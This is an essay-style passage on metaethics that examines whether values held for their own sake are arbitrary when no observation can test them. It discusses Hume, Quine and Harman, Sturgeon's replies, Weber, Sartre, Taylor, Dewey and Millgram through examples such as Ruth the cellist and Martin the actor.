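# Whether intrinsic values are arbitrary if nothing in reality can test them

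## What it means to call an intrinsic value arbitrary

Intrinsic values are the things a person values for their own sake, not for what they lead to. Whether they are arbitrary is a long-running dispute in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what value judgements are and whether anything can justify them. A person can discover that her belief about the world is false when events go differently from what she expected. It is much less clear that any event could show her that she was wrong to value something for its own sake. Some philosophers infer that intrinsic values are arbitrary, meaning that nobody has a reason to hold one rather than another. Their opponents agree that there can be such a reason but disagree about where it would come from.

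A nurse named Ruth might turn down a better-paid job at a hospital across the city because the longer journey would take up her evenings. She wants her evenings so that she can practise the cello, and she practises so that she can play the Bach suites well. If a colleague asked why she wants to play them well, she would have no further reason to give. She does not expect to perform or to earn anything from it, and she would still want it if nobody ever heard her. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, Hume put the same kind of questions to a man who exercises for his health, and thought it absurd to ask for a reason beyond the last answer.

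Ruth values her free evenings instrumentally, as a means, and she values playing well intrinsically. (Other writers call intrinsic values terminal, final or ultimate.) The difference shows when her beliefs change. If she learned that the new hospital ran shorter shifts, she would lose her reason for refusing the post but would want to play well as much as before.

The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* separates the two with a small piece of decision theory. A person chooses among actions $A$, each of which makes various outcomes $O$ more or less probable. A utility function $U$ gives each outcome a number for how much she wants it, and she takes the action with the highest expected utility:

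$$EU(A) = \sum_O U(O)\,P(O \mid A)$$

In the essay's example, someone's sister has pneumonia. Her survival has utility 1 and her death 0. She survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she does not, so the expected utilities are 0.9 and 0.3, and her sibling gives her the drug. If the sibling instead learns of an allergy that cuts her chance of surviving with penicillin to 0.1, the expected utilities become 0.1 with the drug and 0.3 without it, so the sibling withholds it. The evidence changed the probabilities $P$, and therefore the instrumental value of penicillin, but it did not change $U$, which represents the intrinsic values.

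The formula separates probabilities from utilities by stipulation, so it does not prove that evidence never bears on ends. The essay describes actual human goals as a jumble in which people cannot easily tell which of their wants derive from others. Someone who wants to ban guns may take a while to notice that she wants the ban to reduce crime, and that she wants less crime for the sake of people's lives.

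"Intrinsic" also has another meaning, which causes confusion. In *Two distinctions in goodness*, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard (2012) separated whether a good is an end or a means from whether it has its value in itself or gets it from another source. Something can be valued as an end and still get its value from another source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* cites Shelly Kagan's example of the pen with which Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. A collector may treasure the pen for its own sake, but its history makes it special, and an identical pen from the same box would not do. Calling playing well one of Ruth's intrinsic values means only that she wants it as an end, and leaves open whether playing has any worth apart from the people who care about it.

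### Four uses of "arbitrary"

Calling a value arbitrary can mean that it was chosen at random, as if Ruth had tossed a coin to decide between the cello and the violin. Few people form a deep attachment that way, and a choice can also be arbitrary without being random. For example, a government that rations petrol by odd and even number plates follows a strict rule, but the last digit of a plate has nothing to do with who needs fuel.

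The word may instead refer to how she came by the value. Suppose a neighbour happened to leave a cello with her parents when she was nine. If he had left a racing bicycle, she might now spend her evenings cycling. Her value is contingent, meaning it could have been otherwise. But its accidental origin does not settle whether she has a reason for it. Many people know the boiling point of water only because of the school they happened to attend, yet they can still confirm it with a thermometer.

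A choice can also be arbitrary because the options are tied. A shopper facing two identical tins of soup has no reason to take the left one rather than the right, but she has a good reason to take one of them and a standard that both meet.

Philosophers disagree about the more troubling possibility that Ruth has no reason that favours her end over its rivals. Her brother Daniel cares about living in comfort and would have taken the post. On the view that intrinsic values are arbitrary, the only standards that rank playing well against living in comfort are the ones Ruth and Daniel already bring, so there is no independent standard on which the two ends could tie. A value is arbitrary in this sense if a person holds it without any reason that favours it over its rivals, however she came by it.

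Ruth has no further purpose to give after her last answer, but she may still have reasons. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, something can be good without deriving its goodness from any other good, and still owe that goodness to ordinary features, as an experience might be good because it is pleasant. Ruth can say a lot about the suites, such as how hard they are and how a single line implies several voices, without naming any further purpose. It remains open whether such features give her a reason to prefer this end to others, or only describe what she prefers.

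### The argument

To get from "she has no further purpose" to "her end is arbitrary" takes several more steps.

1. A standard is non-arbitrary only if something independent of it can count for or against it.
2. What happens in the world can count against means and forecasts, but not against ultimate ends.
3. Survival excludes some ends but leaves a broad range.
4. Anyone who uses a higher-level preference to choose within that range needs support for that preference too.
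5. So the choice within the range is arbitrary.

Premise 1 relies on the idea that a standard cannot confirm itself, just as nobody can check a ruler by measuring it against itself. If a standard is supported only by its own verdict, a terrible standard could have just as much support. Premise 1 is itself a standard, however, and critics ask what independent thing supports it. Premise 2 generalises from the case of the sick sister. Premise 3 allows for the fact that some ends are hard to sustain, since a community that valued starvation would not last. But Ruth and Daniel will both survive, and so will people with thousands of other ends. Premise 4 addresses Ruth's most natural reply, that she would rather be someone who masters something difficult than someone who is merely comfortable. This is a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have, and Daniel may have an opposing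 one.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that only the world's feedback, survival and higher-level preferences could support an intrinsic value. Someone who thinks careful reflection can discover which ends are worth having could accept premises 2, 3 and 4 and still reject the conclusion.

### How a chain of justification can end

Premise 4 draws on a puzzle about justification that goes back to the ancient sceptic Agrippa. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on skepticism, a challenger asks for a reason for some claim, then for a reason for that reason, and so on. The speaker can give new reasons forever, return to one she has already used, or stop at one she gives no reason for. The sceptic accepts none of these. This refusal rests on what *The Agrippan Trilemma*, a page from Middlebury College, calls the No Free Lunch Principle: one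 claim can justify a person in believing another only if she is already justified in believing the first.

Suppose Ruth endlessly backs each preference with a higher one. An endless series is not always a defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* points out that every natural number has a successor and few people object; whether a regress is a fault depends on what one wanted from the theory that produces it. If Ruth wants to trace her end back to something that already has support, the series never gets her there. If she wants only an answer to each challenge, an endless supply of higher preferences would be enough, though it is hard to believe that anyone has one. Infinitists, who defend endless chains of reasons for beliefs, make a similarly modest claim. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology*, they think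 that offering a good reason improves a belief's standing even before anyone has backed up the reason.

Or Ruth may argue in a circle, saying that she wants to play well because she values mastery, and that she values mastery because she could not play well without it. Nobody would find that persuasive. Coherentists usually defend something larger, a whole set of beliefs in which each is supported by how well they all fit together. Ruth's ends may fit together well, but if Daniel's do too, coherence alone gives her no reason to prefer hers.

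The remaining option is to stop the chain of reasons somewhere. Many philosophers think a chain of ends has to stop. If helping people is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good because it pleases them, then something at the end of the chain must be good in its own right. Monroe Beardsley denied this and argued that all value is extrinsic. Tanner (2007), in *Intrinsic Value and the Argument from Regress*, took a position between the two, arguing that the regress shows the idea of intrinsic value to be a necessary part of moral thinking but does not show that anything has such value. This dispute hardly matters for Ruth and Daniel, because each of them has already stopped somewhere, and even a proof that everyone must stop would not show where. The sceptics had a related complaint about people who stop at an axiom and treat it as agreed. According to the article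 *Agrippa (c. 50 BCE–c. 150 CE)*, Diogenes Laertius observed that there is no such agreement.

Beliefs face the same three endings, so if the trilemma by itself made ultimate ends arbitrary, it would make every belief arbitrary too, including Ruth's belief that the journey to the new hospital takes an hour. Infinitists do argue that beliefs other philosophers treat as basic are arbitrary. To reach a conclusion about values in particular, the argument needs a difference between values and beliefs, which premise 2 has to supply.

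Foundationalists, who think that a chain of beliefs can properly stop, often say that it stops at what a person perceives, because an experience is not another belief that needs an argument. When Ruth timed the journey, for example, the result did not depend on what she believed or hoped, and it could have proved her wrong. Hume saw no comparable test for ultimate ends, which he thought appeal only to human feeling.

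A critic might say, with some justice, that I would be wrong to treat experience as an unquestionable stopping point. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal, and a person who defends her trust in eyesight by citing things she has seen is arguing in a circle. But she can still use her eyesight to discover that it misled her, by laying a ruler along the lines. To keep premise 2, a defender of the argument has to maintain that people can never discover in a similar way that their own ultimate ends are mistaken.

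### Where the main views part company

Moral realists hold that some value claims are true regardless of anyone's attitudes, so Ruth could be mistaken about the worth of playing well even if everybody agreed with her. Anti-realists hold that if there is any truth about its worth, that truth depends somehow on what people care about.

Realists have a regress argument of their own. In *The Constitution of Value*, McGinn considers the idea that things have value only because someone values them, and asks whether the act of valuing has value. If it has none, he finds it hard to see how it could confer any. If it has some, a further act of valuing must have conferred it, and so on without end. The first half of this dilemma looks weak, because it is possible to confer a status without having it, as an unmarried registrar does when she marries a couple.

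Realism does not settle whether Ruth's end is arbitrary. Even if there is a truth about which ends are worth having, Ruth could have hit on it by luck, with no more reason for her end than Daniel has for his. Anti-realism does not commit anyone to arbitrariness either. The two labels are also coarse. Korsgaard, in *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, contrasted a third, "rationalist" kind of theory with subjectivism, which identifies good ends by some psychological state such as desire, and objectivism, which attributes to them a property of intrinsic goodness. Several of the replies to the argument are neither subjectivist nor objectivist in these senses.

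| Position | What its holders reject | Their ground |
|---|---|---|
| People must simply choose their ultimate values | Nothing | They accept the conclusion |
| Experience can correct ultimate values | Premise 2 | Living by an end can give a person grounds to revise it |
| Realism without observational tests | Premise 1, on a narrow reading | Reflection can support a value claim that no event tests |
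| Constructivism: value truths follow from the standpoint of someone who already values something | Premise 1 | A person's other values can support or count against an end |
| Selection leaves little room | Premise 3 | Evolution and social life exclude far more than the argument allows |
| Meta-preferences can end the regress | Premise 4 | A value system that approves of itself needs no further backing |
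| Constitutivism: some standards bind every agent, because being an agent consists partly in being subject to them | Premise 4 | Nobody needs a further preference in order to adopt those standards |
| Reflection leads everyone to the same values | The unstated step | Full information and clear thinking would close the range that survival leaves open |

Whether realists of this kind reject premise 1 depends on what "something independent" means. If it means an outcome that someone could observe, such as the time on Ruth's watch, they reject the premise, and often point to mathematics as a subject where people have reasons without experiments. If it means anything that does not depend on the standard, including a truth about value, they can accept the premise, but they must then explain how Ruth could come to know such a truth.

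## The view that ultimate values cannot be tested and must simply be chosen

Philosophers who accept the whole argument usually begin with Hume's claim that desires cannot be true or false. Hume held in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, that people reason only by tracing abstract relations, as in arithmetic, and by learning from experience what causes what. Neither kind of reasoning moves anyone who does not already care about something. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay a debt, and if he cared about nothing that the money could do, the total would give him no motive.

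Hume then argued that reasoning cannot count against a desire either. A belief can be false because it represents the world, but a passion, his word for any desire or emotion, represents nothing and so cannot conflict with the truth. He thought people could properly call a passion unreasonable only when someone has a false belief about the thing she fears or wants, or has chosen means that will not get it for her. In both cases the mistake is in her judgement, and the desire fades once she sees the mistake. For example, a man who longs for a fruit because he expects it to be delicious stops longing for it when a friend convinces him that it is not.

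Hume thought that reasoning can neither justify nor condemn a preference unless it involves some such mistake. A man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched is not reasoning badly, and neither is a man who accepts his own ruin to spare a stranger some slight discomfort. He meant that both men could know all the facts and still have these preferences. He was not defending selfishness, since the second man is absurdly generous.

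Hume overstated his premise when he claimed that a man's anger refers to an object no more than his height does, since people are nearly always angry at someone. His argument needs only the weaker premise that a desire can have an object without being a claim about how things are. Suppose Ruth plays badly one evening. If she believes that she played well, she is mistaken, whereas a desire to play well would be unsatisfied but not mistaken.

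People do sometimes seem to reason themselves out of an end. Hume replied that calm desires, such as kindness to children or the love of life, cause so little emotion that people mistake them for reasoning. A woman who gives up a plan for revenge because of her children may think reasoning changed her mind, when in fact a calm desire overcame a violent one. This explanation is plausible for many cases, but Hume needed it to be true of all of them, and for that he relied on his earlier argument that reasoning alone can never oppose a passion.

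His argument also leaves a gap when applied to Ruth. She wants to play the suites well, but she also thinks that playing them well is worth the effort, and this looks like a judgement that could be false. An argument that nothing can test her end has to address this judgement as well as the desire. The best-known arguments that try to do this come from two American philosophers, W. V. Quine and Gilbert Harman.

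### Quine on predictions and moral standards

Quine (1978), in *On the Nature of Moral Values*, began with a dog that lies idle while a turnip is out of sight behind a tree. The dog may not know that the turnip is there, or it may not want one. Action depends on both belief and valuation. Moving the turnip into view would let the dog know it is there but would not make the dog want it.

Quine regretted what he called the methodological infirmity of ethics as compared with science. Scientists can check a prediction against events that do not depend on their theory, whereas "we can judge the morality of an act only by our moral standards themselves". In *Quine on Ethics*, Alican (2021) separates several claims in the passage, including one about justification and one about truth.

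Suppose Ruth gives a patient a drug because she expects it to lower his temperature. If the thermometer shows no fall, she was wrong, whatever she hoped. Suppose instead that a colleague gave the drug without asking the patient. Ruth can observe the injection, the patient's complaint and his recovery, but to conclude that her colleague acted wrongly, she also needs a standard, perhaps that patients should decide about their own treatment. The patient's quick recovery counts against that standard only if she brings in another one, such as that health matters more than consent.

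Quine thought that science, because of its links with observation, keeps some claim to truth in the sense of corresponding to the facts. He thought ethics has to settle for truth as coherence, and Daniel's outlook may be as coherent as Ruth's.

Quine later had to explain what makes observation special. His former Harvard colleague Morton White thought that moral feelings could test moral claims much as sensations test scientific ones, as Sinclair (2011) describes in *Morton White's Moral Pragmatism*. Quine's 1986 reply relied on what he called observation sentences, such as "It's raining" and "That's a rabbit". All speakers of a language give the same verdict on such a sentence when they face the same scene. He then considered "That's outrageous". Everyone might condemn the theft of a wreath on sight, but people also call other acts outrageous because of facts that only some witnesses know.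 A bystander who sees a woman empty a till cannot tell whether it is outrageous until he learns whether she owns the shop.

Quine admitted that this is a matter of degree, and agreement on sight seems to be the wrong test anyway. Villagers raised with the same strict manners might all condemn a left-handed handshake the moment they saw one, but their agreement would be no evidence that the handshake was wrong, because their upbringing explains why they agree. An observation supports a claim only if the truth of the claim helps explain why people made the observation. Harman had already built his argument on this idea.

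### Harman's cat and proton

Gilbert Harman (1977), in *Ethics and observation*, first granted that people test moral principles. One such principle is that it is better for five people to live and one to die than the other way round. It gives the right answer when a doctor can save either one badly injured patient or five others, but a terrible answer when a doctor could save five dying patients by cutting up a healthy man and sharing out his organs. The principle therefore fails a test, but the test compares it with people's feelings about an imagined case. Physicists also use thought experiments that draw on their trained sense of what should happen, but they can then run a real experiment.

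Harman also granted that people make moral observations. Someone who turns a corner and sees young hoodlums pour petrol on a cat and set it alight sees that this is wrong, without having to work it out. Harman argued that every observation, in ethics or in science, depends on views the observer already holds, so it is no objection that hers depends on her moral views. Even to see that children are burning a cat, she has to know something about children, cats, petrol and fire.

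He found the difference by asking what explains each observation. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, where charged particles leave visible tracks, and thinks, "There goes a proton." The physicist's training explains part of this, since a visitor would have noticed only a streak of mist. But the best explanation also includes a proton that passed through the chamber and caused the trail. If the physicist's training and expectations explained the thought equally well without a proton, the thought would be no evidence that a proton was there, and so no evidence for the physicist's theory.

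The woman who sees the burning cat thinks, "That's wrong." To explain why, we need to assume that the children really are burning a cat, that she can see them, and that she has a moral outlook on which cruelty is wrong. Harman saw no reason to assume also that burning the cat really *is* wrong, because the explanation already accounts for everything she thinks and feels.

Harman distinguishes two senses of "observation" to answer the objection that the wrongness of the act obviously supports the principle that causing needless suffering is wrong. An observation can be what someone observes, in this case that the act is wrong, or the event of her observing it, which happens in her mind at a particular time. A moral principle may explain why the act is wrong, and so may explain the observation in the first sense, but it does not seem to explain why she had the thought. In physics, the theory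 explains the proton, the proton explains the trail, and the trail explains what the physicist thought. The moral case lacks such a chain because the wrongness of the act does not explain anything that she could see.

Harman considered a possible causal link between the wrongness of the act and what the woman saw. The children might have burned the cat because doing so was wrong. He replied that they would have been moved by their *belief* that it was wrong, which they could have held whether or not it was true.

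Harman also thought that comparing moral principles to mathematics does little to defend them. Numbers do not cause anything and nobody has ever seen one, but physicists use mathematics to explain what they observe, so their observations indirectly support it. He thought moral principles lack this support because explaining an observation never requires a purely moral assumption.

The argument extends easily to ends that have nothing to do with right and wrong. A neighbour's cello, a patient teacher and a liking for difficult tasks would explain why Ruth thinks playing the suites well is worth years of work. According to Alican, Quine thought that all values start from innate likes and dislikes and develop through training, during which people often come to value for its own sake something they first valued as a means. Ruth, for example, may have started practising to please her teacher.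 Such an explanation can be complete without any mention of whether playing well is in fact worth the effort.

Course notes on Harman from Pomona College suggest that he could have strengthened his case by pointing to cultural differences. In a letter of about 1645, an officer besieged in the English Civil War described sending out dogs, cats and worn-out horses with lighted matches tied to them to alarm the enemy, and called it recreation. A modern reader would be horrified by much the same facts that amused the officer, and their upbringing seems to explain the difference. But the letter supports Harman less than it appears to, because a physicist and a visitor also respond differently to the same vapour trail, and the proton is still part of the best explanation of what the physicist thinks.

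The same notes describe two objections. The first is that psychology explains the physicist's observation too, since experimenters have "confirmed" many theories that turned out to be false. This seems unpromising, because an expectation does not leave a trail in a cloud chamber, and in some of those cases later observations helped expose the error. The second, which Nicholas Sturgeon later argued, is that a full explanation of the woman's judgement includes the wrongness of the act.

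Harman wrote that extreme nihilism, the view that nothing is ever right or wrong, is "not an automatic consequence" of his argument, and he described two ways to avoid it. One, which he called moderate nihilism, holds that people make moral judgements to express their feelings or to tell one another what to do. On this view, moral judgements are not defective if they fail to explain observations, since nobody expects "Alas!" or "Close the door!" to explain them either.

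The other way is to show that moral facts consist of facts that do explain observations. No observation of a particular American depends on facts about the average American, but there is plenty of evidence for those facts because people can define them in terms of individual citizens. Some evaluations work like this too. A good watch keeps accurate time, and its accuracy helps explain why it keeps agreeing with the radio time signal. Harman thought that moral facts might likewise consist of facts about people's interests and roles, but he could not say precisely how. The man in Room 306 and the five patients who need his organs all have an interest in staying alive, and listing their interests does not show what the doctor ought to do.

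Ranking Ruth's end against Daniel's raises the same difficulty. People know what they want from a watch, but if they say what they want from a life, they have already sided with Ruth or Daniel. Moderate nihilism does not help either, because it lets each of them go on praising what they love without giving either a reason the other lacks.

### Weber's warring gods

Even if nothing can test an ultimate value, it does not follow that anybody has to choose one. Ruth did not choose to love the cello. Hume thought that desires simply arise in people, many by instinct. To conclude that people must choose, one has to add that their values conflict and that they cannot avoid acting on some at the expense of others.

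In *Science as a Vocation*, a lecture to students, the sociologist Max Weber discussed Tolstoy's complaint that science is meaningless because it does not tell people what to do or how to live. Weber agreed that it does not, but he thought a teacher could still do much to help someone facing such a question. The teacher can tell her what means her end requires and what side effects to expect, make her face facts that are inconvenient for her party, and show her which ultimate outlook her position fits and which it contradicts. But if she finds the necessary means repugnant, she has to decide for herself whether the end justifies them.

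Weber thought reasoning could go no further, because the ultimate positions are in irreconcilable conflict. He compared them to the gods of ancient Greece, where a person might sacrifice to Aphrodite at one time and to Apollo at another. The Sermon on the Mount teaches people not to resist evil, while a rival ethic of dignity holds that anyone who fails to resist evil shares the responsibility when it triumphs. Weber thought science could not refute the Sermon. Each ethic looks like the work of the devil from the standpoint of the other, and he thought each person must decide for himself which to serve.

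The example shows that nobody can fully live by both ethics, but it is weaker evidence that no argument could favour one over the other. Weber thought that experiments cannot settle the matter and that philosophers can do little more than trace a practical stand back to the ultimate position behind it. He supported this limit mostly with examples of deep conflict, but people can disagree deeply about a question that has an answer. Leo Strauss thought that Weber's position led to nihilism.

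### Sartre's student

Sartre (1946), in *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, described a decision of this kind and argued that a person cannot avoid making it alone. During the war, a student came to him for advice. The student wanted to join the Free French Forces in England to avenge his elder brother, who had died in the German offensive of 1940. But his father had quarrelled with his mother and leaned towards collaboration, and she lived only for her remaining son. Staying would certainly help her, while leaving might help a whole nation or might only land him in a Spanish camp or an office, filling in forms.

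Sartre argued that no general morality could settle the student's choice. Christian doctrine requires him to love his neighbour and take the harder road, but he would still have to decide which neighbour to love and which road was harder. Kant's ethics forbids treating anyone merely as a means, but the student risked doing so whichever option he took.

The student therefore thought he should trust his feelings and stay if he loved his mother enough. Sartre replied that the student could learn how strong his love was only from what he did. Staying would show that he loved her enough to stay, so using that love to justify staying would be circular. Asking for advice would not help either, because he would choose an adviser whose answer he could more or less predict. A priest in the resistance would give different advice from one who collaborated. Sartre told him, "You are free, therefore choose,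 that is to say, invent."

Sartre exaggerated the point about feelings. The student had lived with his mother for years, and he could learn something about his love from how he had treated her. But he would learn only what he had cared about so far, not whether to let that love outweigh his brother's death and his country's defeat.

### Choosing and picking

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor thought that Sartre had misdescribed the case. According to Middelkoop, he argued that a person can make the kind of radical choice that Sartre described only if she already has what he called strong evaluations. These are judgements that some things are worth more than others, and not merely that she wants them more. *Responsibility for Self*, the 1976 paper in which *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* finds the term's first appearance, later became Taylor's essay *What is Human Agency?*

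The student's distress supports Taylor, because it makes sense only if his mother and his country both have a claim on him before he decides. If his choice created their claims, he could end his distress by declaring that his mother had none. And if nothing had a claim on him until he chose, it is hard to see what he would be choosing between, or why the choice would distress him.

*Picking and Choosing* (1977), by Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, distinguishes choosing, which is selecting for reasons, from picking. A person picks when she is indifferent between the options but would rather have either than neither, like a shopper looking at two identical tins of soup. If people select their ultimate values for no reason, they seem to be picking them rather than choosing them, and it would be odd to say that someone picks what to live for.

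But the student is not picking, because he is not indifferent. He has strong reasons on each side and no standard for weighing them against each other. The shopper would take one tin if she saw that it was a penny cheaper, but the student would be as torn as before if he heard that volunteers now spent a week less in the Spanish camp. His options were therefore never tied in the way the tins were.

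Sartre expected critics to accuse him of making moral choice a matter of whim. He replied that the student cannot avoid choosing, because even doing nothing is a choice. He added that in choosing for himself the student commits everyone, since nobody can affirm something as good for himself alone. He also compared moral choice to painting. A painter has no rule beforehand for what she ought to paint, yet nobody thinks she works at random, and standards emerge as the parts of the picture come to fit together.

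These answers help Sartre less than he hoped. If a person must choose what he could affirm for everybody, at least one standard applies before he chooses, and Sartre had said that none did. The painter can notice that a picture is going badly only because she already cares about some qualities more than others. If her standard came entirely from the finished picture, she could not use it to judge that she had painted the wrong one.

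Someone who thinks that ultimate values must simply be chosen can give a better reply by dropping the idea that choosing creates values. The student already loves his mother and is already loyal to France, and each gives him a reason to act. The defender needs only Weber's claim that no further standard ranks the two. The student will have a reason for whatever he decides, so he is not picking. But he will have no reason that favours it over the alternative, so his decision is arbitrary in the sense that matters for the argument.

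Taylor also claimed that nobody can do without strong evaluations, and the chapter *Human agents as strong evaluators* (2008) examines this claim. On his view, a person without such a framework would suffer what he called an identity crisis. If he is right, Sartre was wrong to suggest that people can invent their values from nothing. But everyone's need for a framework does not show that any particular one is correct, since people with different frameworks, like Ruth and Daniel, would all be lost without one.

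The better reply has a drawback. On this version, a person has to choose only when her own commitments conflict and nothing she accepts can rank them, which does not happen to most people very often. Ruth turned down the job without any such conflict, because she already cared more about the cello than about the money. If nothing can test what she cares about, her ultimate end is arbitrary even though she never chose it.

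## The view that experience can correct what we value for its own sake

People often say that life taught them what is worth wanting. Suppose an actor named Martin wants fame for its own sake, not for money or better parts. He lands a role in a popular television series and strangers begin to greet him in the street, but within a year he finds fame empty and stops caring about it. He would say that he had been wrong to want fame and that he found this out by getting it. If he is right, premise 2 of the argument is false, because something that happened in the world counted against an ultimate end.

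Philosophers who reject premise 2 disagree about how experience could correct what we value for its own sake. Morton White appealed to moral feelings, an approach Quine rejected.

### White and Quine on moral feelings

White started from holism, a view about science that he shared with Quine. On this view, a scientist cannot test one belief alone, because she needs many others to derive a prediction from it. If she expects litmus paper to turn red and it turns green, she knows at least one of her beliefs is false, but she still has to decide which to give up.

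White thought that experience tests moral beliefs together with factual ones. Sinclair describes his example of a woman who has had an abortion. She believes that anyone who takes the life of a human being does something wrong, that she took the life of a fetus, and that every living fetus in a human womb is a human being. These beliefs imply that she did something wrong, but she does not feel that she did. White compared her feeling to the unexpected green. She can respond by giving up the moral principle or one of the other beliefs, such as the belief that a fetus is a human being.

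Quine refused to count "That's outrageous" as an observation sentence because he saw a difference between sensations and emotions. People who look at a rabbit have reliably similar sensations, but their feelings about an act depend on other information, which they may not share.

White replied that if an observation sentence needs only most speakers to agree, not all of them, then "That's outrageous" qualifies in the clearest cases. Quine himself had relaxed the requirement for small groups of scientists. White also pointed out that a scientist may say "That's green" because of a wavelength reading that most people could not interpret. Finally, he argued that people can take back even a report such as "This looks red" if it conflicts with enough of their other beliefs, and that they can discount a moral feeling for the same reason.

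Quine later accepted that all observation sentences depend to some degree on background beliefs, so he could no longer exclude moral sentences for that reason alone. But he still needed some sentences that depend on such beliefs very little. Owen Flanagan proposed a sentence that calls a particular act of torture cruel. Jay Campbell objected that this combines a description of the torture with the verdict "That's cruel", and that the verdict varies with what people believe. Sinclair thinks the simpler "That's bad" qualifies, because a child can learn much of its use from her parents' reactions to what is in front of her. He doesn't think White's feelings of obligation qualify, because they depend too heavily on other beliefs. Alican adds that other people have no access to these feelings.

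Sinclair's proposal has the same problem as the case of the villagers who all condemn a left-handed handshake. A child whose parents disapprove of left-handedness learns to call it bad as quickly as another child learns to call cruelty bad. Both children also learned the word "rabbit" from their parents, but a rabbit eats lettuce whatever they were taught to call it.

Holism does not have to rely on feelings. In *Neopragmatist epistemology for ethics and the sciences*, Müller (2020) imagines someone who believes that her gardener is always morally faultless and that killing a human being is always wrong. Together, these beliefs imply that the gardener has not killed the cook. If she sees him do it, she knows that her moral outlook contains a mistake.

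She learns something about morality, but probably only that she misjudged the gardener. Nothing she saw would force her to give up the principle about killing, and someone who thought killing permissible could have watched the same murder without having to change his mind. Müller admits that observation matters less in ethics than in science. He claims only that it matters somewhat, and the example supports that claim.

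### Sturgeon's test

Harman argued that when a passer-by sees children burning a cat and thinks "That's wrong", the wrongness of the act does not help explain why the passer-by thinks so. Nicholas Sturgeon replied with a test, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* sets out. If a supposed fact is completely irrelevant to why something happened, the same thing would have happened without it. So we should ask whether the passer-by would still have thought "That's wrong" if the children had not been doing anything wrong.

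Sturgeon thought that she would not have condemned the children if they had been doing nothing wrong. The act was wrong because it was pointlessly cruel, so to be doing nothing wrong, they would have had to be doing something else. Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2021) suggests that they might have been petting the cat, and she would not have condemned them for that. The wrongness of the act therefore passes the test. But it would fail for a man who hates children and assumes they are up to no good whenever they enjoy themselves, because he would have condemned them for petting the cat too.

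Sturgeon thought that moral facts also explain events. He argued that if Hitler had not been depraved, he would have lacked the racism and paranoia that led him to order the extermination of the Jews, and so would not have ordered it. He also believed that slavery in North America was much worse than earlier forms in Latin America. He thought this helps explain why widespread moral opposition to slavery arose in some places and not in others, and why it arose so late in slavery's long history.

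Harman might complain that Sturgeon changed too much. If the petrol, the fire and the cat's pain had stayed the same and only the wrongness had disappeared, the passer-by would have had the same thought. Sturgeon granted this but replied that physicists are in the same position. A physicist who believed that a vapour trail indicated a proton would still have thought that a proton had passed, even if the trail did not indicate one. We believe that protons explain such thoughts because we trust our physics while we assess the explanation, and Sturgeon saw no reason to forbid people to trust their moral beliefs in the same way.

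This is a good reply to the charge that moral facts, unlike other facts, explain nothing. It is much less useful for choosing between standards, because the villagers can use Sturgeon's test too. They think that if the handshake had not been wrong, it would have been right-handed, and they would not have condemned it. Any standard that people apply consistently will pass if they may rely on that standard while testing it. Sturgeon could say that we have other grounds for doubting the villagers, but then we would be rejecting their standard on those grounds rather than because of his test.

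Viggiano (2007) raises a related objection in *Moral Explanations and Ethical Naturalism*. The physicist infers a proton from a trail that the proton caused. The passer-by infers from the act's cruelty that it is wrong, but the cruelty makes it wrong and is not an effect of its wrongness. She is therefore comparing one moral belief with another. Viggiano thinks ethics could have observational tests like those in science only if moral facts cause something that people can use as evidence for them. He finds the Hitler example more helpful here, since people infer Hitler's depravity from deeds it may have caused.

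Even that example does not settle whether moral judgements describe facts. As Neil Sinclair argues, people who think moral judgements express attitudes can also accept that Hitler ordered the Holocaust because he was depraved.

### Dewey and Millgram on learning from an end

Martin seems to have the sort of evidence Viggiano asks for. If fame is not worth having, its emptiness might be an effect he could notice only by becoming famous. John Dewey and Elijah Millgram both thought that people learn about their ends by pursuing them, though they described this learning differently.

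Dewey (1939), in *Theory of Valuation*, denied that people can fix the value of an end before considering the means. He used a story from Charles Lamb in which a house burns down with pigs inside, and the owners discover that they like the taste of roast pork. After that, whenever they want pork, they shut pigs in a house and burn it down. Dewey thought this would not be absurd if the value of an end did not depend on the means to it.

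Someone who accepts premise 2 can reply that the owners also value having somewhere to live, so they are only weighing one end against another. But Dewey also thought that people form ends in response to some lack or conflict, and can observe afterwards whether achieving the end resolved it. Perhaps Martin wanted fame because he had always felt overlooked. If he is now famous and still feels overlooked, his end has failed in a way his friends could confirm.

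But fame now looks like a means to not feeling overlooked, rather than something Martin values for its own sake. Dewey would not have minded, because he thought the further consequences of any end still matter. His view may fit Martin, but it is harder to say what problem Ruth's cello playing is supposed to solve. If she plays because she finds the music worth playing, there may be no earlier problem by which to judge whether she succeeded.

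Millgram's account in *Practical Induction* (1997) fits Ruth better. He argued that people learn what matters much as they learn other general truths, by noticing how particular things turn out and generalising from them. Pleasure and displeasure help them notice how things are turning out. At nine, Ruth had no opinion about Bach. She found one short piece absorbing, then another, and came to think that difficult music was worth the effort. A pupil who found every lesson dreary would have had evidence for the opposite. Millgram thought that people who could reason only about how to satisfy their existing desires would cope badly with anything new.

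Millgram is surely right that people develop ends in this way, but it is harder to show that they are finding out what is worth wanting. Ruth's pleasure might have been a sign that the music was worth playing, or it might just have made her want to play more. Millgram can fairly answer that if trusting pleasure is circular, so is trusting eyesight. But the length of a line helps explain both how it looks and what a ruler shows, whereas Harman could explain Ruth's pleasure and her opinion of the suites by her upbringing and temperament alone.

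### What Martin found out

Before he was famous, Martin expected fame to feel wonderful, and this prediction was false. Hume could accept all of this, since he thought people learn from experience what causes what.

To conclude that fame was not worth wanting for its own sake, Martin needs something more. His reasoning has the same form as Müller's example of the gardener:

1. Fame is worth having for its own sake.
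2. Anything worth having for its own sake satisfies the person who gets it.
3. So fame will satisfy Martin.

Fame did not satisfy Martin, so at least one of the first two claims is false. He gives up the first. But suppose another actor in the series, Stella, has also wanted fame for its own sake and finds it empty. She says she wanted people to know her name, which they do, and never wanted fame for the feeling. She gives up the second claim and still wants to be famous.

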